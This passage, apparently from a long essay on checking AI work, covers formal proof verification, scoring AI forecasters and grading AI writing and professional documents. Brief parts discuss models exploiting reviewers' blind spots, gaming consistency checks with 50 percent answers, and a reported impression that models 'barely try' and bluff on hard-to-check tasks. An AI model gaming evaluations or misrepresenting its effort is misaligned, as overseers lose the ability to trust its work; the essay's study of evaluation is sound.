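Kallel and El Louadi are right that no program can prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but neither can a human expert. Both give fallible verdicts, and Kallel and El Louadi don't show that the expert's will be better. On these numbers, AI audits are already good enough to catch errors that experts miss, but not good enough to replace the experts. A model may also misread a claim when formalizing it and then repeat the mistake in the audit.

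### Proofs that nobody reads

A deeper objection is that checking was never the main purpose of a proof. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read, criticize and simplify the proof and use it in their own work. A long mechanical verification that nobody reads does not go through this process. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) makes the same case against OpenAI's October release.

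Euler's formula is an example of what arguing over a proof can achieve. If a solid has $V$ corners, $E$ edges and $F$ faces, then $V-E+F=2$. A cube gives $8-12+6=2$. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and Euler had no precise definition that excluded it. Mathematicians spent about a century finding counterexamples before they settled what the theorem should cover. A formal proof fixes the definitions at the start, so a proof checker could have accepted a proof of Euler's formula without anyone discovering what was interesting about the exceptions.

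DeMillo and Lipton add that the checker is itself software, and that people have found flaws in Lean that let invalid proofs through. Even a perfect checker would not satisfy them, because they think a verified proof that nobody can read conveys a single bit of information, while a good proof gives other mathematicians ideas they can reuse. They challenge AI companies to pick one result and send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions from the audience.

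Mathematicians who favor formal proof reply that the social process lets mistakes through. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the team behind the 50 journal theorems, told Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* that worry about incomplete and incorrect human proofs prompted this work. The classification of finite simple groups supports that worry. Its proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and Quanta Magazine reports that no person had fully understood it. When the company Axiom Math formalized the proof in late 2026, it found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, so the social process had reached the right conclusion, but no reader could have been sure of that.

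The case for formal proof is even stronger when a model writes the argument, because models can produce convincing proofs that are wrong. Terence Tao told Live Science that requiring models to use a formally verified language would, in principle, solve most of this problem.

Mathematicians have begun to believe some results before they understand them. Yuen gives an example in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. One of the August proofs strengthened a theorem Yuen had proved in 2016. Yuen presumed the new proof was correct, partly because of the Lean formalization, but expected to need time to digest it.

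DeMillo and Lipton seem too pessimistic about whether mathematicians will digest these proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki describe two follow-up papers that used the method of another August result, on non-sofic groups, to construct new examples, so mathematicians evidently learned more from that proof than that it was correct. But these were famous problems with readable manuscripts, and the objection is stronger for the hundreds of less prominent results that OpenAI released in October.

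### What experts added to the Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory is part of the mathematics that physicists use to describe the strong nuclear force. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI gave a committee of five experts a Lean proof that a quantum version of the theory exists as a well-defined mathematical object. In early November the committee, chaired by the physicist David Gross, was checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof agreed with the informal account (Douglas and colleagues, second statement).

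In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, their statement of November 25, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak". The proof was valid, but the theorem did not establish that the constructed object was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction depends on, which a proof checker's kernel does not test.

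The experts were most useful in deciding what a proof would have to show, and the computer could then check whether this one did. Experts could decide this before a model starts work. The company claiming the result would then not choose the test, and the experts would not have to work out afterwards what its theorem left out.

This was close to the best case for an expert audit, because the problem was famous and five leading specialists were willing to spend weeks on it. The committee kept the proof private during the review, which caused considerable controversy. On November 25 it dropped this policy and released the rest of OpenAI's material, marking each item as unassessed.

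## Forecasting: answers that only time can check

A proof checker can evaluate a proof as soon as someone submits it, but someone who asks a model for the chance of a recession next year has to wait until next year to learn what happened. The outcome is excellent ground truth because it doesn't depend on what a reviewer finds convincing.

One outcome is weak evidence about whether a probability was right. If a model gives a 70 percent chance of a recession and none comes, the forecast may still have been sensible, because events with a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0 or 100 percent. Over a hundred unrelated forecasts of 70 percent, about 70 of the events should happen. If only 40 do, the model was overconfident.

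### Scoring a set of forecasts

A forecaster is well *calibrated* if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance happen, and so on for every other probability. The *Brier score* also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. For one question it is

$$(p-y)^2,$$

where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Here are two forecasters on the same five questions:

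| Question | Did it happen? | A's forecast | A's score | B's forecast | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 3 | No | 20% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 4 | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 5 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Average | | | 0.118 | | 0.240 |

B is perfectly calibrated, since three of the five events happened, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of the five to prepare for. A was badly wrong about the fourth event, yet its average score is still half of B's. Five questions are far too few to trust that lead. If the first event had not happened, A would have averaged 0.278 and B 0.280.

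When an event's real chance is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of

$$(p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term is zero only when $p=q$, so forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The second term comes from chance and is usually much larger. For an event with a 50 percent chance, a forecast of 60 percent scores only 0.01 worse on average than a forecast of 50 percent, but the outcome of any one question shifts the comparison by about 0.1 in either direction. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after around 400 independent questions.

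*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses a papal election to show why calibration isn't enough. Giving each of 100 cardinals a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster might give five favorites, including the eventual pope, 10 percent each and the others about 0.5 percent. This forecast is more useful but looks badly calibrated, because one in five of the favorites won instead of one in ten. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly, giving the informed forecast 0.0085 and the uniform one 0.0099. Both scores are tiny because most cardinals had almost no chance, so comparing average Brier scores from different sets of questions is misleading.

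### How models compare with the best human forecasters

*Superforecasters* are people with exceptional records of predicting world events. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with them on two types of question. Market questions come from websites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, where people forecast or bet on events. These questions often concern one-off political or economic developments. A program generates dataset questions from statistics on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. Nobody knows the answers when the systems submit their forecasts.

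The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to beat the superforecasters' median on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Computers have an advantage on these questions because answering them often requires looking up a lot of data and calculating how often something has happened before.

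"Indistinguishable" is weaker than "equal", especially because the superforecasters' record rests on only 57 resolved market questions, along with 521 dataset questions. They made those forecasts in 2024, and the newer systems have answered none of the same questions, as the institute confirmed in Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. ForecastBench therefore has to adjust for differences in difficulty, and the institute acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecasters, has a stake in the comparison, but its objection is fair.

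New systems enter all the time, so some will rank above the human forecasters by luck. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard. By April only one still did, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

Metaculus runs a contest in which people and AI systems forecast the same events, which avoids the problem of comparing them on different questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, on the contest's own scale. The p-value ($p=0.935$) implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. That is too wide to show which group is better, but it rules out anything like the 20-point lead the professionals had in the second quarter of 2025.

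The results of individual bots are harder to interpret. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, 2026, a bot led the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. But with many entrants in a single tournament, one can lead by luck. In Wilson's contest, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

Models have probably been ahead of the general public for longer. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested them on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models appeared to beat the site's crowd of hobbyist forecasters but still trail superforecasters by a wide margin.

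### Tests on questions already answered

A question about next month takes a month to score, and one about 2036 takes a decade. Developers want results sooner, so they often use *backtesting*. They ask a model about events that have already happened, try to limit it to information from before a chosen date, and compare its forecasts with the known outcomes.

The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a 2025 backtest could include the question only if she had already died, which makes the answer no. In one published set of questions, they found at least 3.8 percent had resolved early in this way, and in another, at least 10 percent were trivial to answer for someone who knew they had already resolved. In a third set, which a program had written from news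 reports, even simple classifiers got over 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions right.

Search engines also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and limited the results to before December 2018, pages about the city's virology institute ranked high, although most people had no reason to care about it until the pandemic. A page supposedly from January 2024 mentioned a Nobel Prize announced that October.

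Cutting off the search engine doesn't help if the model learned the outcome in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement from the US central bank and forecasts rising inflation. The model may have inferred this from the statement or remembered what happened next. Developers publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date when a model's training data supposedly ends, but they mean it as guidance for users and it may not be exact. It is safest to test a model only on events from after its release.

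Even a live test can overstate a model's skill if the model copies a prediction market's current odds. It will then match the human crowd without making a forecast of its own. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the market odds and measuring how much it improves on them.

### A thousand questions about one election

Forecasting benchmarks can look much larger than they are, because many questions can depend on the same event. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions about US policy in 2025, each party had an even chance of winning the 2024 election, and the winner determines every answer. A forecaster who says 50 percent each time scores 0.25 whoever wins, where lower is better. A forecaster who answers as if one party were certain to win has an even chance of scoring 0 or 1. The second forecaster's expected score of 0.5 is twice as bad, but that forecaster also has an even chance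 of topping the leaderboard with a perfect score.

Real questions are less closely correlated, but even weak correlations matter. The formula for correlated judges also works for questions. If the scores on 100 questions have an average correlation of 0.1, they carry about as much information as nine independent questions. Adding more questions about the same year can't raise that equivalent above ten. Testing a system over several separate periods helps much more, because the system would have to guess right about a different election or pandemic each time.

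### Questions that never resolve

People often want to know what will happen if they do something. A *conditional* forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens, such as a recession if the government raises taxes. If the government doesn't raise taxes, the forecast can't be scored. When each condition has a 10 percent chance of coming true, only about 100 of 1,000 conditional forecasts can be scored.

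*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains that even after a forecast resolves, we may still not know what effect a policy has. Voters might elect the opposition because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad. The forecast "if the opposition wins, the economy will be weak" would be accurate even if the opposition's policies were harmless. To measure their effect, we would have to see the same year with the other party in power.

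The Forecasting Research Institute is working around this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see how the result differs. This lets them check causal forecasts against actual outcomes, though only inside a game. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so their good results on ordinary questions may not carry over to policy advice.

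### Finding errors without waiting

People can catch some forecasting mistakes before the outcome is known, because a model's probabilities must be consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance that a company will go bankrupt by the end of 2027 and a 20 percent chance that it will by the end of 2028. Any bankruptcy by the end of 2027 also happens by the end of 2028, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

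Replacing both forecasts with 25 percent improves the total Brier score whatever happens to the company:

| Outcome | Score for 30% and 20% | Score for 25% and 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Bankrupt by end of 2027 | 1.130 | 1.125 |
| Bankrupt during 2028 | 0.730 | 0.625 |
| Not bankrupt by end of 2028 | 0.130 | 0.125 |

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed *consistency checks* of this kind in 2023 for evaluating models on questions where people can't supply the right answer. A program can run thousands of them on forecasts for 2050 as easily as on forecasts for next week. Other checks test whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 percent, or whether a conditional forecast fits the forecasts for the two events it combines. Paleka and colleagues cite later work that found language models "not very consistent".

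A failed check proves that at least one number is wrong, but not which one. Passing proves much less, since a model that gives the company a 1 percent chance of bankruptcy by 2027 and 2 percent by 2028 is consistent even if the company is about to collapse. Rewarding a model only for consistency would also work poorly, because it could pass the checks on dates and opposites by answering 50 percent to every such question, giving users no useful information.

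### Can models forecast scientific results?

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 17,429 questions from 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. They asked six models whether a result would appear by a given date, which of four methods would achieve it, when it would appear, and how the model would go about it.

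The best model, GPT-5.4, picked the right method 79 percent of the time on results from after its knowledge cutoff, where guessing would get 25 percent. On the yes-or-no questions, no model scored above 52.6 percent, close to chance. Wu and colleagues conclude that models understand science much better than they can predict it.

The yes-or-no questions don't support that conclusion very well. Each question with the answer "no" alters a real finding, and Wu and colleagues count the altered version as false because the paper's abstract doesn't support it. For example, one paper reported that interactions between metal atoms dominate in certain catalysts, and the altered question asked whether a method would show this for particles smaller than 2 nanometers. The abstract doesn't mention that size, but the claim could still be true. Even when GPT-5.4 could look up the published results with unrestricted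 web search, it got only 60 percent of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 96 percent of the multiple-choice ones. This suggests that the yes-or-no questions are probably measuring something other than forecasting.

The models also tended to predict that results would appear later than they did, with median errors from four months to over two years. At least part of this is because the researchers included only discoveries made by March 2026. For example, if a discovery is equally likely in each of the next ten years, a sensible guess is about five years away. But a researcher who collects discoveries after two years will find only the early ones, and the sensible guess will be too late for all of them.

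In a comparison on 100 AI results, people answered 73 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5 percent correctly. Both had the same background material, but the people answered after the results had come out and had to skip any they recognized. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, so the comparison doesn't show that people would beat the best current models.

The free-text answers could not be matched against an outcome, so another AI model graded them from 0 to 10 for qualities such as novelty and feasibility. To check its grades, three researchers graded 60 of the answers with the same instructions. Their grades had a correlation of only 0.34 with the model's, so the model's grades account for about 12 percent of the variation in theirs. With so few answers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.55.

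Wu and colleagues call this agreement "practically meaningful" and note that the scores differed by only 0.75 points on average. But if most of the human scores are similar, a judge can come that close by giving every answer a typical score. Some of the disagreement may also come from the human graders. Each graded a different 20 answers, so nobody knows how well they would have agreed with one another. Either way, these grades are too unreliable to show which of two research proposals is better, and they don't measure whether a proposal would work.

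### When the best human forecasters are wrong

If outcomes take too long, a developer might instead compare a model's forecasts with those of superforecasters, but superforecasters can be wrong too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of recent forecasts about AI and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

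Some forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had forecast that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. Most forecasts were lower, but models had reached 94 percent by September.

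These misses aren't independent evidence, because nearly all of them depend on how fast AI improved. Anyone who expected rapid progress, whether through insight or luck, now looks good on every question. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output and employment. Todd's results therefore show that even the best forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction, which averaging their answers would not have revealed, but not that superforecasters are bad at forecasting in general.

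AI forecasters made the same mistake. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Suppose a developer had trained a model to match that figure, penalizing it by the squared difference. A 60 percent forecast would have received a penalty of 0.30, and a 5 percent forecast would have received none. If the September solution holds up, scoring against the outcome instead gives a penalty of 0.16 for the 60 percent forecast and 0.90 for the 5 percent forecast.

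### Which forecasts a model can learn from

The most reliable training signal comes from large numbers of short-term questions on unrelated subjects, asked before anyone knows the answers and scored against what happens. The reward for any single forecast depends mostly on luck, but the luck averages out over enough independent questions. The score doesn't depend on whether a person finds the forecast convincing, so training on it doesn't teach a model to exploit a reviewer's blind spots.

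Somebody still has to record the outcomes correctly. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 percent for an AI search tool that did this. If 5 percent of outcomes are recorded wrongly, whether or not the event happened, events with a real chance of 1 percent will appear to happen about 6 percent of the time. A model trained on those records would learn to predict 6 percent, which is a serious mistake if the event is a reactor accident.

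Past questions are far more plentiful than new ones, but they are a riskier source of rewards. A model can earn a high score by remembering the outcome, so training may improve its recall of the news instead of its judgment. Answers can also leak during training, because a model that has just learned who won an election can easily "predict" who won the primary before it. Sorting the questions by date prevents this, but then the model always knows what happened up to shortly before each event, so it practises only short-range forecasting. The scores don't measure whether that skill carries over to forecasts decades ahead.

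To reward a model immediately for a long-range or causal forecast, a developer has to use something other than the outcome, such as agreement with experts, a market's current odds or an AI judge's opinion of the reasoning. These measures produce precise numbers that look like forecasting scores, but they reward the model for sounding right to today's judges. Training on them is therefore oversight-dependent, even though events could one day test the model's probabilities.

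## Writing and professional documents: judgments of quality

People can't judge how well a short story is written by waiting to see what happens, as they can with a forecast. A business plan falls in between, because its figures can be wrong but experienced people will also disagree about what makes one plan better than another. Evaluators of such work have to ask for people's opinions, and how they ask affects the answers they get.

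### How people judge writing

Reward models usually learn from *pairwise preferences*, in which a judge picks the better of two texts. This is simple, but the judge's choice doesn't show whether the chosen text is good or why the judge preferred it.

With a *rating scale*, the judge gives each text a number, such as 4 out of 5 for clarity. This can show that two essays are both bad, but one person's 4 may be another's 3. Guo, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Research-Oriented Human-Centric Evaluation for Foundation Models*, had 82 current or former postgraduates work with models for 20 minutes at a time and rate them on nine such scales. They excluded raters whose scores didn't correlate well enough with other people's. This removes careless raters but also anyone with an unusual opinion, so the remaining raters agree partly because the researchers selected for agreement.

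A *rubric* divides quality into parts, such as reasoning and communication, and the judge scores each one. A checklist contains more specific questions, such as whether a plan for closing a factory mentions consulting the workers' council. These questions leave less to taste, but they cover only what the checklist's author thought of, and a longer answer has more chances to satisfy them. In an *expert critique*, a specialist explains in writing what works and what doesn't. A critique can identify a flaw that no rubric covers, but it takes a long time to write and is hard to turn into a score.

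A reliable judge of proofs reaches the right verdict. A short story may have no single right verdict, so "reliable" has to mean something weaker. It could mean that the same judge would say the same thing tomorrow, that a second judge would agree, or that the average of many judges' ratings predicts what readers will like. The average can predict this even when the judges hardly agree with one another.

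Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{agreement expected by chance}}{1-\text{agreement expected by chance}}.$$

Two people who choose by flipping coins agree half the time and have a kappa of about 0. If two people agree 70 percent of the time when chance would produce 50 percent, their kappa is 0.4.

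### Trained writers and general readers

The most informative experiment on literary prose, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), directly compares the judgments of trained writers and general readers. The researchers asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative-writing programs, to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions and the same 20 sample excerpts. The researchers also *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. None of the writers judged their own work.

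The results come as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than they are. Each one compares the odds of a reader choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, the odds ratio is

$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2.$$

An odds ratio of 8.16 therefore means that readers chose the AI passage about 74 percent of the time, not eight times out of nine. Converted in this way, the results are:

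| Comparison with human writing | Trained writers choosing AI | General readers choosing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, overall quality | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompted AI, closeness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Fine-tuned AI, overall quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuned AI, closeness to the author's style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

Before fine-tuning, general readers judged the AI's writing to be of higher quality, while trained writers preferred the human writing. A developer who asked only general readers would have concluded that the models already wrote better than trained writers. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing, although the trained writers' preference on quality was modest, plausibly between 52 and 63 percent.

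Although their choices split 58 to 42, the trained writers had definite, shared opinions about where the AI had done better and where a person had. Their kappa for these comparisons was 0.67, which means any two of them chose the same passage about 84 percent of the time. The general readers' kappa was only 0.12, and it was 0.08 before fine-tuning, barely above chance. Even so, their overall preference for AI prose was too consistent across thousands of judgments to be luck. Each of their votes is weak evidence about a particular passage, but a reward model trained on many such votes would learn what they have in common.

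### What the readers responded to

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons that the 28 writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers tended to praise passages that flowed well or were easy to follow. The trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and the characters' inner lives, and more often quoted lines as evidence. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long". This was a fair comment on readability, but Wallace is known for very long sentences, and the reader missed what the writer was trying to do.

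The trained writers were partly reacting to surface features too. Software for detecting AI text flagged 97 percent of the prompted AI passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, the more strongly the software rated a passage as AI-written, the less the trained writers liked it, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16 percent of that effect. Fine-tuning removed many of these habits, and the trained writers' preference reversed. The prose may have improved. The writers may also have relied on clichés to spot weak writing, which stopped working once the clichés were gone.

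The researchers interviewed 21 of the writers and told them which passages were AI-written. One admitted to having looked "primarily for just readability", and many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. They may still have been able to judge quality, since a person can recognize a good sentence without knowing who wrote it.

These results apply to short passages with prescribed content. Nobody had to build a plot, and the human writers were imitating someone else's voice. The models are also old. In a more recent *New York Times* quiz, from March 2026 and cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues, more than 86,000 general readers compared human and AI passages, and 54 percent preferred the AI's.

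None of these comparisons shows how readers judge a text when they know who wrote it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon hid the authorship because earlier research had found that people judge writing differently when they believe an AI wrote it. But in the experiment with Microsoft engineers, an AI label made no detectable difference to ratings of code. A plausible reason is that people want code to work, but may value a story partly because a person meant it. After learning who had written what, several writers said that the purpose of writing lay in the process and the intention, and on that view a blind test leaves out part of what readers care about.

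### Professional documents: GDPval

A financial report can read well and still contain the wrong totals. To test models on such work, OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own jobs. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 of these tasks, from 44 occupations. For 220 of them, other professionals in the same field compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Newer models will do better, but the study's evidence on the graders is still useful.

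Appearance affected the results. Claude Opus 4.1 stood out for layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy but had a win rate of only 39 percent. GPT-5 led on tasks that required only text. Patwardhan and colleagues then prompted GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, including by converting each page to an image and looking at it. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Some of that gain may have come from better content, since the prompt also included other checks. The graders had good reason to consider appearance, since a client would reasonably object to a report covered in black squares.

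Hiding the labels didn't fully conceal which model wrote each text, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a score $H$ of 1 if the grader preferred the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is the average of

$$1-|H_1-H_2|,$$

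so two opposite verdicts count as no agreement, and a tie against a preference counts as half. Human experts agreed 70.8 percent of the time on this measure. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with them 65.7 percent of the time, which looks close. But two graders who ignored the work and flipped coins would score 50 percent. Measured from there, the automated grader achieved only about three-quarters as much agreement as a second human expert.

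Graders agreed most often about the weakest models, partly because chance agreement is higher when one side usually loses. If a model wins one comparison in eight, as GPT-4o did, two graders who each pick it at random one time in eight will agree 78 percent of the time. If it wins half its comparisons, graders picking at random will agree only 50 percent of the time. Graders should therefore agree less as models approach the level of human experts, even if they are no worse at judging.

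When experts only state a preference, every loss also counts the same. Other experts reviewed the work on which GPT-5 had lost and judged 23 percent of it better than the human version. They rated about 29 percent bad or worse, including 3 percent that would have been catastrophic if used, such as a wrong diagnosis. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the human version.

The study also estimates how long it takes to check this work. The tasks took a human expert 404 minutes on average, and assessing a model's attempt took 109 minutes. If an expert reviews the model's work and redoes it whenever it is unsatisfactory, using the model saves time only if it succeeds on more than about 27 percent of tasks (109 divided by 404). GPT-5 finished the work about 90 times faster than a person, but the process was only 1.12 times faster once review and rework were included. Even that gain assumes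 the reviewer never accepts bad work by mistake.

Expert grading is slow, so researchers who reuse these tasks often use AI judges. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models agreed with one another on 72 to 77 percent of comparisons. One of them matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, a sample so small that its true rate of agreement with them could be anywhere from about 55 to 84 percent.

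### Executive decisions: EuroExec

A business recommendation is harder to judge than a spreadsheet because much depends on whether the reasoning is sound. In *EuroExec* (August 2026), Arnal, Denfir and colleagues used 413 questions that 47 business experts had written from real cases in Europe. Two experts graded every answer from six models. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5, marked a checklist written for each question, and ranked the answers. The work took more than 4,000 hours.

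An answer counted as solving the problem if its average score was at least 3 and it satisfied at least 60 percent of the checklist. Claude Fable 5 did best, solving 56.9 percent. For 33 of the questions, the question writers also supplied reference answers, which other experts graded blindly alongside the AI answers. The reference answers solved 92.4 percent.

That comparison is unfair to the AI models in two ways. The people who wrote the checklists also wrote the human answers, so they knew what the graders would look for. They also had to keep revising each question or its checklist until a smaller AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfied no more than 60 percent of the checklist. This took about 30 attempts on average, and the human answers were not filtered this way. The rankings are better evidence that the experts wrote better answers. Graders put the human answer first 74 percent of the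 time.

Fable 5 averaged 4.14 on the rubric, close to the human experts' 4.33, but satisfied only 62 percent of the checklist, compared with their 95 percent. The experts' knowledge of the checklist must explain some of that gap. Still, a grader who scored only general qualities would have rated the two nearly equal, even though the AI answers often left out things that an experienced person thought essential.

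The graders also agreed more on the checklist, where the correlation between two graders' scores was 0.52, than on the rubric, where it was 0.29. When they ranked the answers, any two graders put a given pair in the same order about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Yet Arnal and colleagues found that around 150 questions were enough to rank the six models with high confidence. People can therefore use the same judgments to identify which model is better on average and still not know whether a particular answer is any good. Someone choosing a model mostly needs to know the average, but an executive about to act on a plan needs to know whether that plan is good.

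The graders partly separated style from substance, scoring the models lowest overall on reasoning and higher on communication. But each of the five scores correlated strongly with the others. Either good answers tend to be good in every way, or the graders' general impression influenced every score. Communication correlated least with the rest. Arnal and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that length may be the reason, since a short answer is easier to read but covers less.

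An AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, agreed with individual experts more than the experts agreed with one another. A simple explanation is that the judge was more consistent than the experts, since a consistent judge will agree with each of two inconsistent people more than they agree with each other. Arnal and colleagues instead call the result an artifact of the judge exaggerating the differences between strong and weak models. That isn't convincing, because their measure compares only the order of the answers, and exaggerating the differences doesn't change the order. The high agreement doesn't make DeepSeek a good judge, because it could come from a shared taste for polished prose.

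### Experts who could not agree on a research plan

Ratings are even harder to interpret when the document is a scientific analysis. In June 2026 the company AIPOCH tested whether its own add-on, a package of instructions and tools for medical research, improved AI-written work. The models had to plan an analysis of gene activity that would predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 21 of the results from 1 to 7 without knowing how the models had produced them.

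Work done with the add-on scored 5.50 on average, 0.39 higher than work done without it (5.11). But the two experts' ratings of the same piece differed by 0.67 on average. Their intraclass correlation, which is 1 for identical scores and around 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.15, so there was no sign that they agreed on which pieces were better.

Noise in the ratings would matter less in a larger study, because it averages out. Judging by the uncertainty in these results, about 70 pieces would usually be enough to detect a difference of 0.39. The lack of agreement may also mean only that the 21 pieces were similar in quality, which would make them hard for even good judges to rank consistently. But a larger sample would not show whether the ratings reflected sound science, because nobody checked whether the genes the models proposed were related to how patients respond.

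Four reviewers with biomedical training but no specialist expertise also rated the work. For one model, Kimi K2.6, they rated work done with the add-on 1.68 points higher, while the experts saw no improvement. Yao and colleagues suggest that the add-on made the work better organized and easier to read without fixing the problems that concerned the experts. We would expect this if non-specialists reward presentation, but the Kimi result is based on only one piece of work done without the add-on and two done with it. For GPT-5.4, the experts saw a much larger gain than the non-specialists did.

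### Which kinds of writing people can supervise

Bowkis and colleagues are optimistic that people can supervise writing even though it is fuzzy. A more pessimistic view is that people approve of whatever looks good. A Redwood Research author reports that models "barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, and often seem to be bluffing. That is one user's impression, but training that rewards work for looking good could produce such behavior.

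For prose meant mainly to please its readers, the optimistic view is nearly true by definition. If most general readers prefer an AI's passage, it pleases them more, and a developer can measure this accurately by asking enough of them. Trained writers consistently apply a more demanding standard, at least to passages of a few hundred words. It would be a mistake to use general readers' votes in place of that standard, because before fine-tuning, the two groups disagreed about which passages were better.

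The pessimistic view fits better when a document contains claims that the reader can't easily check. EuroExec's general scores didn't reflect large omissions, and the biomarker experts' ratings may have had little to do with whether the science was right. But experts with enough time do judge more than polish. In GDPval, the most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they hadn't followed the instructions. Routine professional work probably falls between these extremes, with experts catching obvious failures and disagreeing about much of the rest.

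None of the three studies of professional documents measured the graders' false acceptance rate, because nobody established in advance which claims were wrong. Researchers could get a first estimate by planting one wrong figure in each of a hundred well-written reports.

Developers who use these judgments for training could also have specialists check the figures and sources while readers separately compare the prose. A single rating combines both judgments, so a pleasant style or flattery can make up for a weak argument.

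## Research: conclusions that no test settles

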